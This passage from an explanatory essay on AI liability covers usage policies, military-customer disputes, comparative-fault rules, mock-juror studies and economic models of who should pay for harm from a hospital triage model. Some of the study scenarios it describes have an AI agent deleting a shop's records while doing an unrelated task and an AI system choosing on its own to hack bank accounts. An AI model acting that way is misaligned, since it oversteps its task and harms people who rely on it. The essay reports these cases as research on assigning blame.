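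Usage policies also affect liability under statutes. Colorado's act doesn't cover a chatbot that only answers consumers' questions if nobody intends it for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits relying on it for them. In the EU, a developer that bans high-risk uses can be exempt from having to help a customer that becomes a provider. A ban should count for much less if the developer knows that customers ignore it. If a company's usage data show thousands of recruiters pasting CVs into its chatbot, the company can't reasonably claim that hiring is an unintended use.

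### Microsoft, Anthropic and their military customers

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military unit that reportedly developed Lavender, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered an outside review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

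Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Out of respect for customers' privacy, Microsoft hadn't looked at the content of the ministry's files and had relied on its own business records, such as contracts, emails and accounts. Those records existed before the reporting, so Microsoft could have asked questions earlier. But a cloud company that routinely read its customers' files would itself be carrying out mass surveillance.

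The policy gave Microsoft a contractual right to stop providing the services, which a vendor without such a policy might lack. But the policy didn't stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the first articles appeared. Microsoft ended only its own contribution, which reduces its responsibility for what the unit does later but not for the help Microsoft had already given.

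Anthropic tried to settle its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons before further use, but the government refused any restrictions beyond the law and twice designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld one designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California ruled against the other designation, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

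The government has a legitimate worry that a supplier may change or withdraw a tool the army depends on mid-operation. Microsoft had shown a year earlier that vendors sometimes cut off military customers. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how a country defends itself. But technical influence over a model is different from a contractual limit on its use. The Pentagon could freeze a tested version of Claude on its own computers, where Anthropic could not alter it, and still promise not to use it for mass surveillance. The worry about sabotage justifies freezing the model, but it doesn't justify refusing the promise.

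### When the customer refuses every limit

A customer that insists on deciding every use for itself should answer for those uses, because it has chosen to be the only party that knows what the model is doing and can stop it. Officials who say that a company has no right to supervise them can't later complain about the company for not doing so.

The developer should still answer for defects and for anything it hid, because a customer that refuses limits on use hasn't agreed to be given false test results. It should also answer for the decision to sell. Asking for a limit doesn't clear a developer that signs without it. If anything, the request is evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse. Whether selling was wrong depends on how likely and serious that misuse was, and on what the customer would have used instead. A developer that refuses to sell isn't responsible for what the customer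 does with a rival's model.

Terms that allow any lawful use may also increase a commercial developer's legal exposure. Colorado's act makes a developer liable for uses that it "contracted for". If it licenses a model to an employer on such terms, the employer's lawyers can argue that the contract covered both hiring and layoffs. A developer that accepts these terms should charge for the extra risk, or at least disclose which uses it has never tested.

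When the deployer is the military, a victim may have nobody to sue. The US government is immune from many claims over combat and over injuries abroad. Its suppliers may also have a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This defence could cover a model built to military requirements, but it might not cover an off-the-shelf model, since the government didn't specify its design.

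In that situation, the person who made the decision has immunity and the company that supplied the tool has a defence. A government indemnity would then be fairer than most indemnities. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, already lets US agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. If the Pentagon wants a model without limits, it could promise to cover the resulting claims, and in return the developer could give up the *Boyle* defence so that victims would have someone to sue.

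## How percentages of fault are set and who pays

If the triage patient wins against both the developer and the hospital in the United States, jurors usually assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the state's liability rules determine how much each defendant owes based on those percentages. The choice of rule can matter more than the percentages, especially if one defendant can't pay.

### What jurors compare

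Only parties whose fault helped cause the injury get a percentage of the fault. Suppose the patient arrived with a high fever that almost any nurse would have noticed, so the hospital helped cause her injury by cutting nurse review. Suppose also that her doctor had told her to go to hospital at once with any fever, and she waited a day. Jurors might hold all three parties partly at fault.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists two things for jurors to weigh: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. There is no formula for combining them, so jurors can reach different answers without making a legal mistake. One who cares most about knowledge may blame the developer more, because it had found the exact defect and mentioned it only deep in the manual,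 while one who cares most about who could have stopped the injury may blame the hospital more.

The comparison is stranger when the developer is strictly liable, because jurors must weigh a product defect against someone else's carelessness, even if the developer tested the model well. California's Supreme Court allowed this kind of comparison in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), and juries seem to manage it, but the resulting percentage doesn't measure how much blame the developer deserves.

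### From percentages to payments

Suppose the jurors put 30 percent of the fault on the developer, 60 percent on the hospital and 10 percent on the patient, whose loss is $1,000,000. Most states apply some form of comparative negligence, which reduces her damages by her own share, so she can recover up to $900,000. How much she actually gets depends on the rule for dividing liability between the defendants:

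- Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, which is $300,000 for the developer and $600,000 for the hospital.
- Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $900,000 from either company. If the developer pays it all, it can claim $600,000 back from the hospital.
- Under reallocation, the companies start with their own shares. If one can't pay, the court spreads the missing share among the remaining parties, including the patient, in proportion to their fault.

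If the hospital is insolvent, reallocation divides its $600,000 share between the developer and the patient in the ratio 30 to 10. The developer takes on $450,000 of it and pays $750,000 in total, while the patient does not recover the other $150,000.

| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | If the hospital is insolvent | If the developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
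| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Reallocation by fault | $900,000 | $750,000 | about $857,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a party with at least 51 percent | $900,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Most American laws that spread an uncollectible share by fault do so proportionally, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California court refused to split a missing share equally and instead raised the remaining defendants' shares from 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent.

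Several liability makes the patient bear the risk that a defendant goes bankrupt, although she was the least at fault. The victims in the Tesla case had a similar problem, because Tesla owed only its own third of the compensatory damages. Joint and several liability might instead make a developer with 1 percent of the fault pay for nearly everything. Reallocation looks like the fairest compromise when the patient is partly to blame, because neither she nor the developer caused the hospital's insolvency. If she is blameless, the developer pays the full loss under reallocation, just as it would under joint and several liability.

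Under some rules, a single percentage point of fault can greatly change what a party recovers or owes. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, a patient with even 1 percent of the fault recovers nothing. Other states bar her claim only if her share reaches 50 or 51 percent. Under the rule in the last row of the table, the most a developer could owe the patient would rise from $500,000 to $900,000 if its share rose from 50 to 51 percent.

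### An experiment with mock jurors

A real verdict form has no line for the AI system, because the system isn't a legal person and can't pay. In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people would blame the system if given the option, and what they do with that blame when they don't have it. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

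Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in each of which the victim lost $100,000:

- A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to convince her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and adds a fast that his friend suggested.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later repeats passages from it to strangers.
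- An AI agent deletes a shop's records while trying to speed up a restaurant's website on the same server.

Before starting, participants learned simplified legal tests of carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then went through three phases:

1. They divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. The researchers told them that the system could not bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
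3. They learned how the law turns fault into payments, then divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed what each party might owe.

About 36 percent of participants (69 of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did this much more often when the company's product had contributed to the harm. The system got a share of the fault in about four in ten judgments about the novel and the deleted records, but in 16 percent of those about the fake kidnapping and 10 percent of those about the diet. Blaming the system was only weakly related to believing that AI can plan or feel. One participant gave the agent 65 percent of the fault for the deleted records and put no separate blame on the company, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

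In the second phase, much of this blame went to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The absolute measure counts any overall rise in the combined share of the victim and the user, on the assumption that the company should take over all of its system's fault. The stricter proportional measure counts only the part of that rise that exceeds what scaling up everyone's original share to fill the gap would produce.

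They illustrate the difference with three participants, P167, P099 and P033, who began with identical percentages in the case of the novel:

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, phase 1 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| P167, phase 2 | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| P099, phase 2 | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| P033, phase 2 | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

P167 moved all 15 points to the company, so there was no leak on either measure. P099 moved 7 points to the company, 2 to the author and 6 to the editor, an absolute leak of 8 points. There was no proportional leak, because P099 had scaled up the original shares. Those were 10 for the author, 40 for the company and 35 for the editor, which add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41. P033's changes were a leak on both measures, because they gave the author and the editor much more than scaling would and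 cut the company's share by 10 points when its AI system was removed from the form.

If the editor has no money and liability is several, the author recovers $55,000 under P167's figures, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, or 73 percent. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 percent, excluding two judgments that had put all the fault on the system and so left no other shares to scale. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame toward users and victims, because the higher one depends on the view that the company should answer for everything its system does. Even so, some of those participants may just have changed their minds. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the form, so there is no way to tell how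 many did.

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings so that the victim gets paid. Some participants learned only the proportional rules, while others learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with half the fault. Participants moved a percentage across the threshold they had learned about in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, which had not been told about the threshold. Across the four threshold rules combined, findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, but no single rule had a clear effect.

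The few who moved a percentage across the threshold rarely admitted why. One lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, which allowed the claim, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent by assuming that the company had led the editor to think the novel would be safe, though nothing in the case description suggested this. Real juries may adjust their percentages more to change the outcome, since they see the injured person. Nguyen and colleagues cite an observational study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 percent where doing so would bar the claim.

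Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments by the absolute measure. It also wouldn't help if jurors assigned no fault to the company, like the participant who blamed the agent for the deleted records.

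### When the developer and the deployer are different companies

In all four cases, the same company had developed and deployed the AI system, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a hospital. Nguyen and colleagues reply that separate companies can settle the division by contract. That works only partly, because a contract doesn't bind the patient, the damages she can collect may depend on the percentages if one company goes bankrupt, and Colorado's relative-fault rule requires courts to divide fault in discrimination cases.

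When the developer and deployer are separate companies, it is also unclear which should take over the AI system's share. If the system resembles an employee, the hospital should take it, because American courts add an employee's share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45 percent, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. If the system resembles a product, its share should go to the developer. In the triage case, if jurors wanted to put 15 percent of the fault on the model, the court's choice of theory would determine whether the hospital or the developer owed that $150,000.

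It would be better to ask why the jurors blame the model. If they blame it for a weakness that came from its training, its share of the fault belongs to the developer. If they blame it for making decisions that no nurse checked, its share belongs to the hospital, which removed the nurses.

### Experiments on developers and deployers

In the experiment closest to the triage case, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told 406 Americans about a hospital that uses an AI system to assess emergency patients. A woman arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the system classifies her as non-critical. After eight hours, she either gets medication or dies of a heart attack. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hospital deserved, from 0 to 6. An earlier study with 209 people used the same scale for a firm whose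 AI system rejects a job applicant. (The paper calls the hospital and the firm "users", but they are deployers in the vocabulary used here.)

| Case | Developer | Deployer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no explanation given | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.25 |
| Hiring, rejected "because you are a woman" | 5.25 | 5.07 | 3.18 |
| Hospital, patient gets medication | 4.16 | 4.40 | 3.15 |
| Hospital, patient dies | 4.63 | 5.16 | 3.75 |

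People blamed both companies heavily, and usually blamed the deployer a little more. A third study, with 538 people and more varied hospital cases, gave similar results, with blame ratings of 4.47 for the developer and 5.17 for the hospital when the patient died. Across the studies, a discriminatory reason for the decision increased blame for the developer most, and a death increased blame for the hospital most. Lima and colleagues suggest that people respond to what each party controls, since the developer shapes how the system decides and the hospital chooses where to use it.

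That pattern is sensible, but these ratings are not percentages of fault. The stories left out what the developer had tested and whether a nurse checked the results, so the answers reflect people's starting assumptions more than their judgment of anyone's conduct.

The order seems to reverse when people are asked who should pay. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in damages in 37 scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025) also reports that people expect developers to bear the largest share in most cases, though it probably draws on the same survey. People may judge blame and payment differently, perhaps because they think developers can afford more, or the scenarios may differ too much to compare.

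In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) added a developer to a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user orders the hacking. The developer knew from tests that the system could do this but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the user asks only for money, the system chooses to hack, and the developer never ran the tests. Of the 159 people in the analysis, 81 judged the first version and 78 the second.

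Participants rated the developer as an important cause in both versions. In the first, they blamed the malicious user more than the developer but thought the developer better able to foresee the harm. Their ratings of the developer's causal role and blame did not differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that people don't treat a failure to test as much of an excuse. (The comparison isn't clean, because the user's conduct changed as well.)

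Ratings of the user were lower than in an earlier study that didn't mention the developer, while ratings of the AI system were nearly the same. Participants scored each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. The drop was clearest in the second version, even though its user had also left the system unsupervised. A hospital might therefore be blamed less if it keeps reminding the jury of the developer's role. However, the user in these stories was an individual who gave the system an instruction, and people may be less forgiving of a hospital.

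### When a human shares control

Experiments about car crashes suggest that people can blame a machine's maker less when a person was meant to supervise the machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a main driver and a backup driver shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. In the first study, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

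When only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, people judged humans and machines about equally harshly. But when the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was driving. If a machine was driving and a human was supervising, the machine scored 57 for blame and the human 73. If a human was driving and a machine was supervising, the machine scored 53 and the human 78. When machines played both roles, each scored about 68, so putting a human in the other role reduced the blame on the machine by 11 to 15 points.

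In a second study, with 779 people, some answered questions about the manufacturer instead of the car. The average for car and company was 76 when a fully autonomous car hit the pedestrian, but 60 when a human supervisor had also failed to act. A third study, about cars that had to hit either one person or five, found no such difference.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) found a similar pattern when a machine hands control to a person. In experiments about a car crash and a racially biased bail decision, participants put most of the fault on the person who took over, even when that person had little chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, participants split the fault equally. These results give some experimental support for the moral crumple zone.

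A jury might likewise blame a nurse more than the companies that set up the review, even if the nurse had only seconds to check the model's ranking. Since the hospital is legally responsible for its nurses, a share of the fault would then shift from the developer to the hospital. The Tesla jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, which fits this pattern, but he wasn't watching the road, so the jury may have been right.

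None of these experiments asked people to divide 100 percent of the fault between a developer and a hospital after learning what each knew and did. A useful experiment would tell some people that the developer in the triage case disclosed the defect, tell others that it hid the defect, and compare the share of fault each group assigns to the hospital.

### Whether lay blame should guide the law

Ordinary people's judgments already affect the law wherever juries divide fault. Carro and Lagnado add that judges' decisions about causation also often rest on common sense. Lima and colleagues make a democratic argument for considering public opinion, warning that rules which ignore it can produce a legal system the public no longer recognises. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) worry that people will feel a harm is unresolved if the law disregards their expectations about punishment. But *The Conflict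 Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), a survey of 3,315 US residents, found that people wanted to punish AI systems, a wish existing law has no way to satisfy.

The best argument for relying on jurors is that they can rank parties fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more "yes" answers received at least as much fault as the other 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random.

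Jurors are much worse at deciding how big each share should be. When two parties had the same marks against them, participants gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random shuffling. A law that makes $400,000 depend on the difference between 50 and 51 percent therefore relies on the part of the verdict that jurors decide least reliably.

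Laypeople can also base blame on the wrong facts. In the hospital experiment, blame for the hospital rose from 4.40 to 5.16 when the patient died, although the hospital had done the same thing in both versions. A death should increase the damages, but it isn't further evidence that the hospital was careless. Lima and colleagues measured blame for each party on a separate scale, and blaming the AI system didn't reduce blame for the developer. But on a form where the shares must add up to 100, any share given to the system leaves less for the other parties.

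Short online surveys don't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other for days. A trial might correct some of these errors, but it might also strengthen the sympathy and anger that surveys provoke only weakly.

Courts can give juries more help without replacing them. In Avery's last study, teaching people about the problems with handoffs partly corrected their bias against the human operator, so judges could allow expert evidence on how well people supervise machines. Jurors could also be required to state on the verdict form what each company knew and which precautions it skipped before they assign any percentages. Legislators, not jurors, should decide who pays an insolvent company's share, because evidence about the parties' conduct can't answer that question.

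## Which division of liability prevents the most harm

Jurors divide fault after an injury by looking at what each party did, while economists are more interested in what the parties will do next time. If the developer and the hospital know in advance who will have to pay, they can work out whether a precaution is worth its cost, and some ways of dividing liability lead them to better decisions than others.

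### The cost of care and the cost of harm

The usual economic test is to choose the rule that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)L

The developer spends x on care and the deployer spends y. The harm would cause a loss L, and its probability, p(x, y), falls as either company spends more. The expected harm is p times L, the average loss over many repetitions. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) uses the same formula, with h for the loss, for an injurer and a victim who can both take care. In the triage case the patient can do very little, so the two parties are the developer and the deployer.

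The figures below are invented and cover one hospital for one year, with a loss of $1,000,000.

| What the companies do | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Only the developer acts, by fixing the model | $12,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Only the hospital acts, by restoring nurse review | $6,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $26,000 |
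| Both act | $18,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $23,000 |

The fewest patients are harmed if both the developer and the hospital act, but the total cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest if only the developer acts. Once the developer has fixed the model, restoring review costs $6,000 and prevents only $5,000 of expected harm. Someone who thinks the hospital should restore review anyway is rejecting the test, or at least the $1,000,000 figure.

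The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this way of thinking famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi's best-known idea is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, so only the injurer should take the precaution.

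In the triage case, the developer's precaution is the better choice if only one party acts, because it prevents $10,000 more harm than the hospital's for an extra $6,000. It is easy to pick the hospital by mistake, because its precaution costs half as much and prevents more harm per dollar ($3.33 against $2.50).

Shavell also warns that looking for a single cheapest avoider is misleading when both parties should take some care. The triage case is close to that situation. If the loss were more than $1,200,000, nurse review would be worth restoring even after the fix. Legal costs could also make it worth restoring. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If each $1,000,000 payment costs $2,000,000 once administration is included, the total is $32,000 when only the developer acts and $28,000 when both do.

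### Who acts under each rule

Suppose the companies are strictly liable, can pay, and make their decisions separately. If the developer bears the whole loss, it fixes the model, because that reduces its expected cost from $40,000 to $22,000. The hospital bears none of the loss, so it does nothing. If the hospital bears the whole loss, it restores review, because that reduces its expected cost from $40,000 to $26,000, and the developer does nothing. The total expected cost is therefore $4,000 a year lower when the developer is liable.

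An equal split is less predictable. Each company pays for its own precaution and half of the harm:

| | Hospital keeps the cut | Hospital restores review |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer does nothing** | Developer $20,000, hospital $20,000 | Developer $10,000, hospital $16,000 |
| **Developer fixes the model** | Developer $17,000, hospital $5,000 | Developer $14,500, hospital $8,500 |

The hospital is better off restoring review only if the developer doesn't fix the model, and the developer is better off fixing the model only if the hospital doesn't restore review. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which one company acts and neither would gain by changing its decision alone. Each company would prefer the outcome in which the other acts. One outcome costs $22,000 in total and the other costs $26,000.

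The order of events makes the worse outcome more likely. The developer usually finishes the model before the hospital decides how many nurses to assign. The developer can predict that the hospital will restore review if the model still has the weakness, so it expects to pay $10,000 if it does nothing and $17,000 if it fixes the model. Shavell analyses this kind of anticipation in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*. With these figures, the developer can rely on the hospital to act unless its own share of liability is more than 70 percent. An equal split gives the company that moves first a reason to leave the problem to the other, even if the split seems fair.

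Shavell shows that when two injurers act separately, a fixed split of liability gives each too little reason to take care, because each bears only part of the loss. A negligence rule can avoid this because, if it works perfectly, a company that is careless while the other is careful pays for the whole loss. But the court must first decide what each company should have done. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

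By Hand's formula, the hospital is negligent if it cuts review while the model has the weakness, because the cut saves $6,000 but adds $20,000 of expected harm. If the developer has fixed the model, the same cut adds only $5,000 and isn't negligent. A court therefore can't judge the hospital's staffing without knowing what the developer did and what the hospital had reason to believe about it. If the developer falsely announces a fix, a sensible hospital will cut review, expecting a total cost of $22,000, but the real cost will be $40,000.

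Negligence also has a weakness that Shavell was the first to analyse carefully. A company that takes proper care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to limit how widely people use its product. Suppose a small hospital would gain $15,000 a year by using the fixed model instead of ordinary triage. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge at least $22,000 to cover the fix and the expected damages, so the hospital doesn't buy. Under negligence, the developer can charge $12,000, which covers only the fix, so the hospital buys the model and gains $3,000 while its patients bear $10,000 of expected harm. This weakness matters most for systems that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful.

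### Bargaining and fixes that serve many hospitals

The companies might reach the better outcome under any of these rules by making a deal. If the hospital bears the whole loss, a fix would reduce its expected cost from $26,000 to $10,000, so it would pay up to $16,000 for work that costs the developer $12,000. At a price of $14,000, each company gains $2,000. Economists associate this argument with Ronald Coase's 1960 article on harms between neighbours. If bargaining is easy, the same company takes the precaution under every rule, and the choice of rule affects only who pays for it.

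Bargaining over AI products is often difficult. A hospital that buys on standard terms may have nobody to negotiate with, and it won't pay for a fix it can't verify. A contract can also undo a good liability rule. If the developer is liable but an indemnity clause passes the cost to the hospital, the developer loses its reason to fix the model.

The case for making the developer pay is much stronger when one fix serves many customers. Suppose ten hospitals use the model and the fix still costs $12,000 in total. The total cost is $112,000 if the developer fixes the model and $260,000 if every hospital restores review instead. Even an equal split of liability is enough to make the fix worthwhile for the developer, which expects to pay $62,000 if it fixes the model and the hospitals all keep their cuts to review, but $100,000 if it leaves the problem to them. If the hospitals were fully liable,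 each would be willing to pay for the fix but would hope that another would pay first, unless the developer could sell the fixed version separately.

This is probably the best economic argument for putting most of the liability on developers of widely used models. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from how one hospital uses a model, such as giving nurses ten seconds per patient, because a fix by the developer is unlikely to remove them all.

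### When only the developer knows how good the model is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a deployer who can't see the developer's precautions. The deployer, called the "operator" in the paper, is an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one that is worth more to her but may injure someone else. She can buy advice from an AI system, which is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates.

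Everybody knows how reliable the underlying technology is. The developer can spend money to make it more reliable, but nobody else sees how much. The expert can pay to check a piece of advice. Checking catches some hallucinations and never flags a sound answer as one. Her reputation also suffers if a patient is harmed, no matter who has to pay compensation.

If the operator is liable, she makes the right decisions about when to check the AI's advice and when to follow it, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that the buyer can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but less than it should, because it ignores some of the benefit to the operator. The operator may then follow bad advice, knowing that the developer will pay for the harm.

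Which rule is better depends on how good the technology already is. If it is very poor, nobody uses it for risky decisions under either rule. In the middle range, checking by operators prevents a lot of harm, so operator liability can be better even though the developer stops investing. Once the technology is good enough, checking adds too little to justify the lost investment, and developer liability is better. Operator liability can be better only if it leads operators to check, because it has no other advantage to offset the lost investment.

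De Chiara and colleagues plot an example in which checking catches 80 percent of hallucinations. Its figures imply that operator liability is better when the system's baseline reliability is between about 14 and 65 percent, and that developer liability is better above that. (A system that is 65 percent reliable gives correct advice about 82 percent of the time, since half of its hallucinations are right by luck.) Liable operators would keep checking until reliability reached about 89 percent, so developer liability becomes the better rule well before checking stops being worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

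Some of their other results are less intuitive. Better human checkers can make the AI system worse, because a developer that expects others to catch its errors has less reason to prevent them. A rule that makes the operator liable unless she checks the advice leads to too much checking. If a court can confirm that she checked but not what she found, she may even discover a hallucination, follow the advice anyway and let the developer pay. A hospital would have a similar incentive if it only had to show that a nurse had clicked "reviewed".

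The experiments on radiologists and other doctors suggest that people catch fewer AI errors than this example assumes, at least in some tasks. In those tasks there is less reason to make the deployer liable. But De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability would produce the best result on both sides if the developer's investment were publicly visible, because buyers would pay for reliability they could see. Independent testing could therefore partly replace developer liability.

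The model includes only one developer and omits insolvency and contracts that reassign liability. A legislature also couldn't easily tell when a technology had passed the point at which the rule should change, and different uses would pass it at different times. Setting the rule by type of use and reviewing it every few years would be more practical.

### Dividing liability by where the problem comes from

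*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler division based on the source of the harm. It separates exogenous data problems, which arise independently of what the provider and users do (such as when a change in the world makes the training data out of date), from endogenous problems, which people create by gaming or attacking the system. An attack by an outsider counts as endogenous, so it is misleading to describe the distinction as outside versus inside the system, as people sometimes do.

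The developer would be liable for exogenous problems. For endogenous problems, the deployer would be liable if the system rarely changes after installation, and both companies would be liable if it is continually updated. The paper's example of a rarely changing system is a car park that reads number plates. If the country introduces a new plate design, the problem is exogenous and the developer has to supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the problem is endogenous and the car park bears the loss. In a chatbot that learns from its users, people can inject bad data, and both the developer of the model and the company offering the chatbot can do something about it.

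The proposal works well when the source of a problem shows who can fix it most cheaply, but the source doesn't always show this. If a sticker fools the plate reader in every garage, the developer could correct this once, whereas each garage would have to hire somebody to watch the gate. The triage model's weakness resembles an exogenous data problem, so the proposal would assign it to the developer, which agrees with the $22,000 outcome. But the hospital's decision to cut review isn't a data problem, so the proposal doesn't cover it.

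Kretschmer and colleagues expect joint liability to make developers and deployers work together, and want to stop developers from passing their obligations to customers by contract. Joint liability works if the companies plan their precautions together, because together they bear the whole loss. If they decide separately, each may wait for the other to act, as with an equal split.

### Losses larger than a company's assets

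The results so far assume that whoever is liable can pay. A company with few assets treats a large loss like a small one, because it can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the triage developer bears the whole loss but has only $300,000. It expects to pay $12,000 if it does nothing (4 percent of $300,000) and $15,000 if it fixes the model, so it does nothing. The hospital does nothing either, and the total cost is $40,000, the highest in the table. The fix saves the developer money only if it has more than about $400,000 in assets.

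Making a second company cover the shortfall can restore the incentive. Hay and Spier, in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, find that making only a product's users liable is most efficient if they can pay for the harm they do. If they can't, the manufacturer should usually pay the rest. Suppose a clinic with $200,000 replaces the hospital. If the clinic alone is liable, it does nothing, because restoring review costs $6,000 and reduces its expected payments by only $4,000. If the developer must cover the other $800,000, it fixes the model, because doing so reduces its expected cost from $32,000 to $20,000. Hay and Spier identify exceptions, for example when customers differ in wealth. Their conclusion about users who can pay also assumes that users can see how safe the product is, which De Chiara and colleagues think is unrealistic for AI.

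Insurance helps prevent harm if the insurer can tell whether the customer is careful. If an insurer charges the developer $40,000 to cover the unfixed model and $10,000 to cover the fixed one, the developer can save $30,000 in premiums by spending $12,000 on the fix. If the insurer can't tell whether the model has been fixed, it has to charge the same either way, and a fully insured developer gains nothing from the fix. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is most attractive when insurers can observe precautions and may make things worse when they can't. Companies with few assets won't buy full cover voluntarily, because they would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

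A regulator could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. That would keep out companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, but also some small ones whose products do more good than harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No company could pay for the worst harms feared from advanced AI, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. But he thinks ordinary damages are not enough. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, the company would pay no more if the disaster were ten times larger.

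Weil's solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to make the company pay earlier. When a system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, and that harm shows that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse harm, for which nobody could have collected compensation.

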